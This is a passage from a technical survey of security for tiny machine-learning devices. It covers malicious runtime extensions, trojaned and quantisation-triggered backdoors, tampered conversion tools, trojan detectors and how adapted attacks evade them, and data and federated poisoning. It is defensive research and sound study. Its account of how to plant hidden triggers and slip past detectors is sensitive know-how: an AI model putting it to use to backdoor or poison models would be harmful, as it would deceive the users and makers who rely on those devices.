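The keyword-spotting model leaves about 312 KB of flash free on its 1 MB chip, and signed updates would take up less than a fifth of that. TLS with its networking software would fit in its smallest version (about 85 KB) but not its largest (340 KB). Tsiatsikas and colleagues say the survey found TLS "computationally infeasible" for TinyML, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. Nobody in the survey measured TLS and a neural network running together on such a chip, so the effect on speed and battery life is unknown.

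A device can reject forged updates without TLS by checking each update's signature, but an eavesdropper on an unencrypted connection can still copy the model.

Somvanshi and colleagues are less optimistic, arguing that limited computing resources make strong cryptography hard to implement on TinyML devices and that dedicated security hardware adds significantly to cost and power use. The hardware cost is a problem for a sensor that sells for a few dollars. But a signature check runs only at start-up or during an update, so it is easier for a device to handle than constant encryption.

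### Trusting the software that runs the model

All of these checks depend on the maker having signed something sound. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the flaw is in the runtime, the software that trains or runs a model. Many runtimes accept third-party extensions, usually to use faster hardware. The researchers built a malicious extension that would gain access to numbers passing through the model if a developer installed it, expecting a speedup.

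Planting a trojan normally requires poisoning a noticeable share of the training set. The extension strengthened the effect of poisoned data during training, so a single poisoned image was enough for an attack success rate of more than 97 per cent on three standard image collections. The researchers also showed that an extension could alter a clean model's output scores while the model was running. The device would then give wrong answers even though its stored weights matched the maker's original exactly.

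Code signing doesn't solve this problem, because it shows where a package came from, not what it does. Five malware scanners failed to flag the extension. Rahaman and colleagues attribute this to a lack of public detection rules for such attacks, so the extension may still be detectable.

The tests covered ONNX Runtime and TensorRT, which run on much larger machines than microcontrollers. In TensorRT, the extension could access only the inputs of its own operation, but in ONNX Runtime's training software it could change weights.

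On a microcontroller, the maker usually compiles the runtime into the firmware, so an outsider can't add an extension later without getting past the firmware's protections. The danger is greater on the maker's own computers, where developers train and convert the model and assemble the firmware from other people's code. If a malicious component got in there, the maker would sign it and send it to every customer. The experiment supports this concern for training, but it doesn't show that an attack on inference would work in a runtime as small as a microcontroller's.

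### What EU law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, published on EUR-Lex, makes some of these protections a legal duty for products with digital elements. Where the maker's risk assessment shows that the requirements apply, products must:

- control access and report possible unauthorised access;
- protect stored data, programs and settings against "manipulation or modification not authorised by the user", and report corruption;
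- limit the ways in, including external interfaces;
- allow security updates to fix vulnerabilities.

Makers must also distribute updates securely and check that third-party components, including free software, don't compromise the product. They must normally support a product for at least five years, or for its expected life if that is shorter. The requirements don't name secure boot, signatures or rollback counters, but a networked lock probably couldn't meet them without some way of authenticating its updates.

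Read literally, the phrase "not authorised by the user" would also cover a vendor who secretly changed the model in a customer's device, which matters for the disputes between vendors and customers described earlier. No court has had to decide this, because the requirement isn't in force yet.

The Act lists smart door locks, microcontrollers with security functions and many health-monitoring wearables as "important" products, which can face stricter checks before sale. The list excludes wearables already covered by EU medical device law. Makers of products that count as high-risk AI systems should also consider data poisoning and other attempts to alter the system's behaviour.

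Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report any vulnerability that they know attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. This duty also covers products that reached the market before the 2027 date, but the security requirements apply to those products only if someone substantially modifies them after it. A lock that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore never have authenticated updates and still not breach this Act. A company that breaks the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

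The first technical standard, a set of general principles, came out on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 others are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The timeline on the Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* pages lists a further batch for 30 October 2027, so some makers may get the standard for their product only six weeks before the deadline.

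## Trojans: models that misbehave only on a trigger

Secure boot and memory locks don't help if the maker signs a model that already contains a trojan, and such a model usually does well on ordinary accuracy tests.

### How one model can be both right and wrong

A network that reads traffic signs learns during training which features go with which class, such as a red octagon with "stop". If an attacker also teaches it that a small yellow square goes with "speed limit", the square becomes another feature, and a very reliable one because it looks the same in every picture.

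Some neurons in the network (the units that each compute one sum) may respond to almost nothing except the trigger. On an ordinary picture, the sum in such a neuron is negative, so the activation function turns it into zero and the neuron doesn't affect the result. When the trigger is present, the sum is positive, and the neuron raises the "speed limit" score above every other class's. Huckelberry and colleagues describe trojaned networks roughly this way, as a mixture of clean neurons and backdoor neurons, though some newer attacks deliberately blur the difference.

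Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, define a successful trojan by two conditions:

- on ordinary inputs, the model gives the correct class at least 1 − ε₁ of the time;
- on inputs with the trigger, it gives the adversary's class at least 1 − ε₂ of the time.

Both ε₁ and ε₂ are typically below 0.05. The first condition concerns clean accuracy, which is all that an ordinary test measures, and the second concerns the attack success rate. Testers who don't know the trigger can't try every possibility. The trigger need not be a square, but even a square of 3 by 3 pixels fits into a 32-by-32 picture in 900 positions, and with 24-bit colour there are about 10⁶⁵ ways to colour its nine pixels.

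### From yellow squares to signal filters

The idea goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). *BadNets* addressed the risk to people who pay someone else to train a network, or download a finished one, because training is expensive. The researchers trojaned a classifier of handwritten digits and then one for US street signs. The triggers on the signs were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each the size of a Post-it note. The network classified more than 90 per cent of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean pictures stayed high. The trojan also partly survived retraining for a new task, where the trigger lowered accuracy by 25 per cent on average. This matters for TinyML because developers often start from a ready-made model.

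*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018) removed the adversary's need for the original training data. Huckelberry and colleagues explain that the adversary can generate a substitute from the model itself. Anyone who obtains a finished model can therefore retrain it with a trojan and pass it on. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) describes six classes of entry point for such attacks, including tampered code, outsourced training and pretrained models.

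Triggers have also become harder to see. Some later attacks warp the whole image slightly instead of adding a patch, and others use a different trigger for each input. Few of these attacks were tested on sound, motion or heart signals, which are common inputs on microcontrollers. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) describes an attack on a brain–computer interface in which the trigger is a filter applied to the signal before it reaches the network. Most sensor devices process their signals in a similar way first, so an adversary might be able to put a trigger in that step without tampering with the sensor or the model.

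Small networks can also hold trojans. Huckelberry and colleagues list LeNet-5, a digit classifier small enough for a microcontroller, among the networks where trojans have worked.

### Trojans added to a finished model

An adversary can also alter a trained model without retraining it. *Towards Practical Deployment Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2022) argues that models are more exposed once deployed than during training, because experts usually train them in secure environments but deploy them on ordinary users' devices.

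*DeepPayload* (2021) is the best-known test on phone models. The attack adds a branch to the network containing a small detector, which checks each input for the trigger and replaces the model's answer if it finds one. In tests on five models with samples from 30 users, the trigger worked 93.5 per cent of the time. The branch delayed each answer by less than 2 milliseconds and reduced accuracy by at most 1.4 per cent. The researchers also found 54 vulnerable apps on Google Play, including popular and security-critical ones. In *MalModel* (2026), Hua, Wang and colleagues successfully attacked 41 per cent of the apps with on-device models, though their aim was to hide malware inside the model, not to change its answers.

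The 54 apps are evidence about phones, where anyone can download an app and unpack it. An interpreted model on a microcontroller has much the same form, a list of operations that an adversary could extend, but the adversary must first get past the locks and signatures on the flash. The extra branch must also fit in the remaining memory and use only operations the firmware supports. Google's microcontroller software supports about 130 operations, against more than 1,400 in full TensorFlow, and makers often include only those their model needs. A detector that takes 2 milliseconds on a phone would take much longer on a microcontroller. If the maker has compiled the network into machine code, there is no list to extend. The attack would therefore probably work on an unlocked device with an interpreted model and spare memory, but not on many others.

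The branch changes the model file, so comparing the file with a clean copy would reveal it. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that this comparison would miss. The trojan is in the circuits of an accelerator, a chip that speeds up neural networks. The accelerator replaces 30 parameters of a traffic-sign model as it processes them, but leaves the stored model unchanged. Those 30 were 0.069 per cent of the total, so the model had only about 43,000 parameters and would fit easily on a microcontroller. However, the attack requires tampering with the accelerator's design, and most microcontrollers have no accelerator.

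Flipping a few stored bits can also plant a trojan. In the attack by Hommes and colleagues, the trigger is a hardware fault rather than part of the input.

### Trojans that appear after conversion

Nearly every TinyML model goes through quantisation after training, and this step can activate a trojan that was inactive before it.

Quantization can introduce a trojan because rounding is many-to-one. At a scale of 0.005, every weight between 0.3125 and 0.3175 becomes the integer 63. Many different full-precision models (with 32-bit floating-point weights) therefore convert to the same integers, and some may behave differently from the converted model. In a model that hasn't been tampered with, the rounding errors are small and mostly cancel out. But an adversary who controls the training knows the rounding rule in advance and can train a model whose errors add up to a trojan. Dardini, Stanzione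 and colleagues (2026) make the same point formally in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*: certifying the full-precision model doesn't guarantee that the converted one behaves the same way.

*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The attack success rate was 9 to 29 per cent at full precision and 96 to 100 per cent after conversion to 4 bits. The 9 per cent probably means no trojan behaviour at all, because a perfect clean model would score 10 per cent if the count included pictures that really belonged to the adversary's class. The method was less dependable at 8 bits, the usual format for TinyML, and its success rate on one network was only about 31 per cent. A replication in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (2026) reached over 90 per cent.

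The result that matters most for microcontrollers comes from Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, who used TensorFlow Lite, the standard conversion tool for these devices. They trained three common image networks on three collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The trigger was a white square in the corner. All figures are percentages, and "converted" means 8-bit:

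| Data and network | Accuracy, clean model, converted | Accuracy, trojaned model, converted | Attack success before conversion | Attack success after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG16 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 1.0 | 99.3 |
| MNIST, ResNet18 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 0.2 | 100.0 |
| MNIST, ResNet50 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 0.2 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 91.9 | 92.1 | 0.8 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 93.4 | 93.5 | 0.6 | 99.7 |
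| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 93.6 | 93.8 | 0.5 | 99.8 |
| GTSRB, VGG16 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 0.4 | 98.8 |
| GTSRB, ResNet18 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 0.3 | 99.8 |
| GTSRB, ResNet50 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 0.3 | 99.5 |

Before conversion, the trigger had almost no effect, and its few successes were the kind of mistakes any clean model makes. After conversion, it worked almost every time. Checking accuracy would not have exposed the trojans, because no trojaned model was more than 0.15 points worse than its clean counterpart, and four of the nine were slightly better.

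The user's choices during conversion made little difference to the trojan. TensorFlow Lite uses about 100 sample inputs to set the range of the activations. When Ma and colleagues used images of traffic signs as the samples for a CIFAR-10 model, its accuracy fell by nearly two percentage points, but the trojan still worked every time. They reported the problem to Google's team, who confirmed that adjusting TensorFlow Lite would not fix it because the problem comes from post-training quantisation in general.

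All three networks are too big for a microcontroller. ResNet18, the smallest, has about 11 million weights, or 11 MB at 8 bits each. Ma and colleagues expect networks with more parameters to be more vulnerable, so their success rates may not hold for a model of 20 or 300 KB. The nearest evidence comes from MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) reports success rates of about 97 per cent on it at 8 bits with two different attacks.

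### Trojans from a tampered conversion tool

Those attacks use an untampered tool to convert a malicious model. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the conversion itself. The user trains a clean model without interference from the adversary, then converts it with a tampered tool or an untrustworthy online service, which inserts the backdoor by rounding some weights in the wrong direction.

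How well this works depends on the number of bits. These are the percentages for CIFAR-10:

| Network | Bits | Accuracy, honest conversion | Accuracy, tampered conversion | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 87.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 35.1 |
| VGG-16 | 4 | 90.3 | 89.7 | 99.9 |
| VGG-16 | 8 | 91.1 | 90.5 | 61.3 |
| Vision transformer | 4 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
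| Vision transformer | 8 | 97.5 | 97.2 | 99.2 |

Rounding a weight the wrong way changes it less at 8 bits than at 4, because the steps are finer. On ResNet-18 and VGG-16, which are convolutional networks like most TinyML image models, the 8-bit attack was usually either unreliable or easy to notice. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, it succeeded 95 per cent of the time on ResNet-18, but accuracy fell from 53 to 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues point out that the most constrained devices may need 4-bit or even 2-bit models. A maker who moves from 8 bits to 4 to save memory also lets this adversary change each weight by more.

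A user who has kept the original model can look for such tampering by comparing its weights with the converted ones. A weight of 0.3137 is 62.74 steps of 0.005, so rounding to the nearest integer gives 63. Storing 62 would move the weight by 0.74 of a step, more than the half step that rounding to the nearest integer allows. Some legitimate tools also round away from the nearest integer to gain accuracy, so a mismatch isn't proof of an attack. The comparison can't detect Ma and colleagues' trojan, because every weight in it is rounded to the nearest integer.

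### Breaking the trojan during conversion

If a trojan depends on exactly how the weights round, changing the rounding may disable it. Ma and colleagues recommend adding a little random noise to the weights before conversion, so that a weight that would have rounded to 54 rounds to 53 or 55 instead. In their tests, a small amount of noise removed the trojan with little effect on accuracy. A larger amount brought it back, apparently because the noise undid the changes that had kept the trojan inactive at full precision.

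Yang and colleagues compared noise with three purpose-built methods. EFRAP rounds some weights away from the nearest integer. LAC adjusts each layer so that its activations match those of the full-precision model. QVec, their own method, measures how far conversion shifts each weight and subtracts a multiple of that shift beforehand. For example, with a step size of 0.005, a weight of 0.3137 rounds up to 0.315, a shift of 0.0013. Subtracting that shift once gives 0.3124, which rounds down to 0.310. QVec therefore changes the direction in which some weights round, much as EFRAP does.

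On the 8-bit MobileNetV2, noise cut one attack's success rate from 97 to 6 per cent. Against the other attack, *Qu-ANTI-zation*, it left the success rate at 35 per cent and cut accuracy from 86 to 66 per cent. EFRAP and LAC reduced both attacks' success rates to about 1 per cent or less with little or no loss of accuracy, while QVec reduced them to 0.2 and 5 per cent. EFRAP and LAC did better than QVec in three of the four tests on this network, including both at 4 bits, although Yang and colleagues describe QVec as the more consistent method. QVec also picks the multiple that gives the lowest attack success rate, which a defender can't measure without knowing the trigger.

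All of this work happens before deployment, so it adds no load on the device. But it doesn't remove ordinary trojans, which are also active at full precision, and it can't help if the attacker controls the conversion tool.

### Looking for the trigger

Most detectors predate these attacks, and their designers had full-precision models in mind.

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that, when added to any input, makes the model choose that class. These changes are of similar size for all classes in a clean model, but in a trojaned model a much smaller change is enough for the adversary's class, because the model has learned to choose that class when it sees the trigger. In one trojaned CIFAR-10 model that Pandey and Ye tested, the change for the adversary's class had a size of 215.6, and the median across classes was 282.1. Neural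 Cleanse divides this gap by the typical deviation from the median and flags the model if the result is above 2.

Under that rule, Neural Cleanse in its standard form can never flag a model with only two classes, such as a TinyML person detector. Two numbers always lie equally far from their median, so the result is always 1 or less, whatever the model contains.

ABS (artificial brain stimulation) raises the output of one neuron at a time and checks whether the model switches to the same class for every input. If it does, ABS tries to construct an input pattern that activates that neuron, and flags the model if the pattern produces that class more than 88 per cent of the time.

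Activation clustering runs every training example through the network, records the activations just before the output layer, and uses them to split each class into two groups. If the "speed limit" class contains both real speed-limit signs and stop signs with a yellow square, the two kinds should form clearly separate groups.

STRIP checks inputs while the model is in use. It makes copies of each input, blends each copy with a different clean example, and runs them all through the model. An ordinary picture of a cat stops looking like a cat when blended with other images, so the model's answers vary. If the input contains a trigger, the answer stays the same, because the trigger overrides everything else. STRIP measures this variation as entropy, which is low when the answers agree.

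| Method | What the checker needs | What it assumes | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights, clean inputs | A small trigger that works on every input; three or more classes | A computer, before deployment |
| ABS | Weights, clean inputs | A few neurons carry the trojan; the trigger works on every input | A computer, before deployment |
| Activation clustering | The training data | Triggered examples form their own group | A computer, by whoever has the data |
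| STRIP | Clean inputs to blend | The trigger survives blending and works on every input | A computer, or a device with time to spare |

Ma and colleagues describe a STRIP check as taking about 20 inferences. Zhang and colleagues timed a small two-word detector at 48.9 milliseconds per inference, so checking one input would take about a second. That is too slow for a device that listens all the time, but perhaps fast enough for a lock that opens ten times a day, if it has room to store the clean examples the check needs. Huckelberry and colleagues list trigger detection on the device as an open question and generally favour defences applied before deployment.

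### Which version to check

Pandey and Ye tested five defences, including all of the above except ABS, on two ResNet-18 models, each with an ordinary trojan. At full precision, Neural Cleanse detected both trojans and the other four defences detected neither. After the models were converted to 8 bits, no defence detected either trojan, although the trojans still worked more than 99 per cent of the time.

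These figures are weaker evidence against the defences than they appear. Pandey and Ye's protocol gave the defences only clean data, so activation clustering had no poisoned examples to find and STRIP had no triggered inputs. Neural Cleanse's failure at 8 bits also looks like a failure of its search, because it returned the same trigger size, 27.9, for all ten classes. The search follows gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, and integer models don't readily provide them. Someone checking the converted model can rebuild it in floating-point arithmetic from its integers and scales, but Ma and colleagues note that TensorFlow Lite has no tool for this and that few ordinary users could do it.

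Pandey and Ye recommend running detectors before conversion, where they work better, and also testing the exact configuration that will ship. Makers who ran detectors only before conversion would have missed all nine of Ma and colleagues' trojans. At full precision, Neural Cleanse flagged one of the nine models, and it named the wrong classes. After conversion had activated the trojans, it flagged four. Checking at full precision is still worthwhile for ordinary trojans, but makers also need to check the converted model to test for trojans that conversion activates.

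An adversary who knows about the detectors can evade them. Neural Cleanse, ABS and STRIP all assume that a trigger works on every input, but a source-specific trigger works only on certain kinds. For example, a pair of glasses might open a face-recognition lock for some faces but not others. Ma and colleagues built a converted ResNet18 with such a trigger, which succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time, and all three methods missed it. Neural Cleanse detected seven of nine models from Chen and colleagues' tampered conversion tool, but none after the researchers adapted the attack to evade it.

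### Pruning as a repair

Fine-pruning tries to remove a trojan without first finding the trigger. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, deletes the neurons that stay inactive, and briefly retrains the rest to recover any lost accuracy. This assumes the trojan depends on neurons that clean inputs don't use. The defender has to do this before deployment, on a machine that can train the network, but it adds no work for the device and may make the model smaller.

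That assumption may hold less well for TinyML. Designers have already compressed these networks to fit into kilobytes, so they probably have fewer idle neurons, and a trojan would have to share neurons with the normal task. Deleting the shared neurons would reduce accuracy.

Ma and colleagues expect retraining would also remove a trojan that appears only after conversion. However, they assume the victim has little computing power or expertise, since anyone able to retrain the model could have trained their own.

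## Poisoning the data a model learns from

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* that poisoned data cannot corrupt a model whose weights are already fixed. Most microcontrollers run such models, so an adversary who attacks after deployment has to get a retrained copy past the locks and signatures described earlier.

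A slower way to poison a model is through its maker. Conditions in use drift away from the original training data, and *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (Raghuwanshi, Bhatia et al., 2026) calls retraining the obvious remedy. If the maker retrains on recordings from devices in the field, an adversary can feed false signals to some of those devices and wait for the maker to sign and distribute the retrained model. If the model learns on the device itself, or jointly with other devices, the adversary does not need to wait.

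### Where bad data enters training

Training searches for the weights that make the total error on the training data as small as possible. Gräfe, Mager and colleagues (2025), in *RockNet*, write the total error for N devices as

L(W) = Σᵢ Σ₍ₓ,꜀₎ ℓ(h_W(x), c)

The first sum runs over the devices and the second over the examples each device has collected. Each example is an input x with its correct class c. W stands for the weights, h_W(x) is the model's prediction, and the loss ℓ grows as the prediction gets worse. For a device that learns alone, N is 1.

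An adversary who can't change W directly can still change the training examples. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that change only the label c (label flipping), those that change only the input x (clean-label attacks), and those that change both or invent whole examples. Most backdoor attacks change both the input and the label.

Suppose a model has a single weight, which should match a pump's normal vibration, and the loss is the mean squared difference between the weight and each reading. The weight that minimises the loss is the average reading. With 95 true readings of 10 and 5 false readings of 30, training sets the weight to 11. With 15 true readings and the same 5 false ones, it sets the weight to 15. The same number of false readings can therefore shift a model trained on a device with a few dozen examples more than one trained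 in a data centre with millions.

Kravchik and colleagues describe an adversary who chooses false training data so that the retrained model will fail to detect one planned attack. The false data must not set off an alarm, and the retrained model must not raise alarms about normal data. This is harder than rewriting the weights in flash, because the adversary can influence them only through the training data.

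### What a microcontroller can learn

As described earlier, devices that learn usually save memory by training only a small final part of the network. Raghuwanshi and colleagues compare this with other choices, using figures from an earlier study of a small image network, with accuracy averaged over eight image collections:

| What the device updates | Accuracy | Memory beyond the last-layer method |
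|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 60% | – |
| Biases in the last 36 layers | 64% | 134 KB |
| Everything in the last 36 layers | 70% | 545 KB |
| Selected weights in selected layers | 72% | 138 KB |

Software designed for selective updates used at most 141 KB of memory, compared with 2,939 KB for updating the whole network with standard microcontroller routines. It also cut the training time per image from 8.5 seconds to 0.37 seconds.

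Freezing most of the network limits what poisoned data can change, but it doesn't prevent the attack. The last layer determines which features count towards which class, and training it on poisoned data can make it confuse two classes.

*RockNet* spreads one model over as many as 20 boards, each with a 64 MHz processor and 256 KB of RAM. It trains the model from scratch on data from all the boards, with no frozen, pretrained part. False examples from one board could therefore affect the answers of all 20, though Gräfe and colleagues did not study poisoning.

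Labels are another weak point. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Unleashing the Power of Continual Learning on Non-Centralized Devices* that devices in the field have few labelled examples. If the labels come from a user pressing a button, anyone holding the device can supply false ones.

### What it can remember

A network that trains only on new data tends to lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The simplest remedy is a replay buffer, a store of old examples that the device mixes into each new round of training. *MicroQonv* (2026) describes latent replay, a version that uses fewer resources by storing the frozen layers' activations for each image instead of the image itself.

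*Latent Replay Detection* (2026) compresses these activations to about 150 bytes per example, compared with more than 10 KB for a small image, so over 400 examples fit into 64 KB. *AHC* (2026) reduces them to about 88 bytes by averaging the features over the whole image.

The compression makes past data hard to check, because nobody can spot a sticker in the corner of the original picture by looking at 88 bytes of averaged features. If a poisoned example gets into the buffer, the device trains on it repeatedly. *AHC* also replaces its recent examples oldest first, so an adversary who supplies enough inputs could push out all the clean ones in that part of the buffer.

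Keeping the raw data is seldom possible. Four sensor signals, recorded once a second at one byte each, take up 2.4 MB in a week, which is more than the total flash on any of the microcontroller boards compared at the start.

*RockNet* and *Latent Replay Detection* both ran on real microcontrollers. None of the poisoning experiments below did.

### Detectors that learn to overlook an attack

Kravchik and colleagues used recordings from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. They chose seven attacks that falsify a tank's water level reading, for example by reporting a low level so that the controller lets the tank overflow. Their detector was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. The detector raises an alarm if the reproduction differs too much from the input for several readings in a row.

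The adversary controlled one sensor and knew everything about the detector. The detector retrained only on data that had raised no alarm, so the adversary had to shift the false readings gradually toward the planned attack.

When the detector processed two readings at a time, the simpler of two poisoning methods hid all seven attacks, using 1 to 11 false sequences for each. When the detector processed 30 readings at a time, the same method hid six attacks, using 5 to 39 false sequences for each. The more elaborate method hid six attacks with two readings and four with 30.

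Earlier the same year, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) had found in *Can't Boil This Frog* that they could poison such detectors only for a few types and sizes of attack. The later results are worse for the defender, but they come from attacks simulated on recorded data. In tests with artificial signals, calculating the false readings took 28 to 84 seconds per step on a cloud server, which Kravchik and colleagues consider too slow for poisoning in real time. The detector handled only three or four signals at once, so a similar one might fit on a microcontroller.

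### One bad batch

Pawlak and colleagues studied continual learning, in which a model learns a series of tasks one after another. Their adversary can corrupt the data for one task but can't see the model or any other data. They divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each. In the third task, they applied a standard image distortion, of which blurring is one example, to every training image of one class and left the labels correct. For comparison, they trained the same network on all ten classes at once. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent:

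| Classes tested | In sequence, clean | In sequence, poisoned | All at once, clean | All at once, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From earlier tasks | 62.3 | 43.8 | 93.4 | 93.8 |
| From the poisoned task | 50.2 | 41.9 | 93.6 | 46.2 |
| From later tasks | 63.9 | 50.2 | 92.4 | 92.7 |
| All ten | 60.5 | 46.0 | 93.1 | 83.8 |

When the network learned all the tasks at once, the damage stayed within the poisoned task. When it learned them in sequence, the damage spread to classes the adversary had not poisoned, because the poisoned batch contained no clean examples of those classes to limit how much the weights changed. A replay buffer restores some of this protection if its examples are clean, so a device with a small buffer is easier to poison, as well as harder to check.

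The figures for training in sequence come from a method called Learning without Forgetting. With another common method, the same attack lowered total accuracy only from 18.2 to 14.8 per cent, but the model trained that way forgot most of what it had learned even without an attack.

The adversary also needs to control nearly all the data for the affected classes. On the larger CIFAR-100 collection, corrupting 80 per cent of the images in those classes did much less harm than corrupting all of them. That much control would be difficult to get in a data centre with many data suppliers, but a wearable may get a whole batch from one person.

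### Streaming models for IoT networks

*Online AutoML* (Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) tested five models on recorded traffic from a network of connected devices. The models update with every new example. They were decision trees and groups of trees, not neural networks, and the paper reports no test on a microcontroller.

With 40 per cent of the training labels flipped, one model's accuracy fell from 89.8 to 19.1 per cent and another's from 93.6 to 28.6 per cent. Two others stayed at exactly 94.2 per cent. All their scores, with and without the attack, match those of a program that always gives the most common answer, so they may have learned nothing for the attack to damage. Their unchanged accuracy is therefore probably not a sign of robustness.

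The steep falls are also puzzling, since correct labels still outnumbered false ones. Nwokoye and colleagues used one dataset and leave repeated runs to future work. Random noise did less harm than flipped labels. None of the five models fell by more than a percentage point when noise was added to every training example, although one fell to 61 per cent when it was added to 40 per cent of the examples.

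### Federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train one model together without sharing their data. Raghuwanshi and colleagues describe the usual cycle:

1. A server sends the current model to the participating devices.
2. Each device trains the model on its own data.
3. Each device sends back its new weights but keeps the data.
4. The server combines the weights into a new shared model and sends it out again.

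The standard way to combine them is to average the changes. Vuillod, Hector and colleagues (2026), in *Model Poisoning against Federated Model Adaptation with Chain of Bit-Flips*, write this as

W_new = W_old + (λ/P) Σₖ Δₖ

Here Δₖ is the change that device k made, P is the number of devices in the round, and λ controls the size of the server's step. If λ is 1 and one device in five raises a weight by 1.0 while the others leave it unchanged, the shared weight rises by 0.2. Averaging weakens a single bad device's change, but every device then receives what remains of it. The server can't inspect the data behind an update because the arrangement exists to keep that data private.

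In some federated learning systems, devices exchange models directly with their neighbours instead of through a server. In *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025), the harm from flipping labels at some nodes spread to others several steps away. The researchers poisoned the nodes that had performed best, which a real attacker might not be able to identify.

Federated learning is still rare on microcontrollers, partly because every device needs enough memory to train the whole model. Gräfe and colleagues found only one earlier communication system designed for distributed learning on such low-power hardware, and its developers had tested it on three devices. Somvanshi and colleagues list the lack of support for federated learning among the field's gaps.

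### Corrupting a shared model through one participant

Vuillod and colleagues planted a backdoor in a shared model without poisoning any data. Their adversary flips bits in one participant's model weights during training, and the participant then sends the damaged weights to the server as an ordinary update. The adversary knows the public pretrained model the federation started from, but not the participants' data or their training task.

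Flipping the chosen bits once did not work, because averaging diluted the change. The researchers therefore spread a series of smaller changes over many rounds, with at most ten flips each time the victim took part:

| Model | Participants | Chosen per round | Total flips | Rounds with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 5 | 165 | 19 |
| VGG-16 | 10 | 5 | 186 | 21 |
| Vision transformer | 10 | 5 | 202 | 24 |
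| ResNet-18 | 100 | 10 | 347 | 44 |

On ResNet-18 with ten participants, the attack success rate reached 94 per cent, and accuracy on clean inputs did not visibly fall. The backdoor was still highly effective after more than 1,000 rounds. On VGG-16, the success rate was still above 60 per cent at that point.

An attack counts as a success here whenever the model gives a wrong answer with the trigger present, so the success rate includes mistakes the model would have made anyway. In the test with 100 participants, the rate started at 80 per cent because the barely trained model was right only about 30 per cent of the time.

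All of this was simulated, and it doesn't transfer directly to microcontrollers. The researchers had in mind Rowhammer, in which a program disturbs bits in the same machine's DRAM, the main memory of larger computers. Microcontrollers normally use SRAM and often run only one program.

The models also used 32-bit weights, and flipping a single bit can change such a weight enormously. In one example, the aim was to change a weight from 0.064 to 0.913. An 8-bit weight can't go outside its layer's range, which was −0.635 to 0.635 in the earlier example. That limit may not protect devices that learn, since one latent replay method that *MicroQonv* describes uses 8-bit numbers for inference but 32-bit numbers for training.

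### Screening the data

Kravchik and colleagues' detector excluded any training data that raised an alarm, but the attacks still succeeded. Lowering the alarm threshold made poisoning harder and stopped some attacks completely. This takes no extra memory, but a threshold that is too low causes false alarms. On the water plant data, the researchers could cut the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing any.

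Using 30 readings instead of one also helped, and lowered the overall detection score only from 0.846 to 0.828 (1 is perfect), but the device has to hold more readings and run a larger network. A third option is to run two detectors side by side, each using a different number of readings. On artificial signals, hiding a large attack from both detectors took 62 false sequences, compared with 8 for one alone and 5 for the other. This option requires memory and computing time for a second model.

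Standard screening looks for a few odd examples among many good ones, so it works poorly when the whole batch is poisoned. Testing accuracy on part of the new data doesn't help much either, because that part is poisoned too. In Pawlak and colleagues' tests, poisoned models did reasonably well on poisoned data and much worse on clean images.

Nwokoye and colleagues tried adversarial training, which adds a deliberately corrupted copy of each batch to make the model more tolerant of bad data. This doubles the training work. With the defence, one model scored 90.6 per cent when every label was flipped, but its score without an attack fell from 93.6 to 11.2 per cent. Alarms for changes in the data also failed to detect the flipped labels, as none coincided with one.

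### Robust aggregation and limits on updates

Data screening can't detect Vuillod and colleagues' attack, because the data is clean. Comparing the weights with fixed reference values doesn't work either, because training is supposed to change them.

A federation's server can instead reject unusual updates or combine updates to reduce the influence of extreme values. If four devices leave a weight unchanged and one raises it by 1.0, the average change is 0.2 but the median is 0. Neither method adds work for the devices. However, an uncompromised device in unusual surroundings also sends unusual updates, so the shared model may never learn from that device. Vuillod and colleagues did not test the median.

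The researchers did test norm clipping, which scales down a participant's weights if their overall size exceeds a limit. Clipping takes little computation, but the server has to do it because an adversary who controls a device could skip the step. At the usual limits, the attack still worked at least partly. Stricter limits blocked the original attack, but an adapted version got past most of them with about four times as many bit flips, a number the researchers consider unrealistic for Rowhammer.

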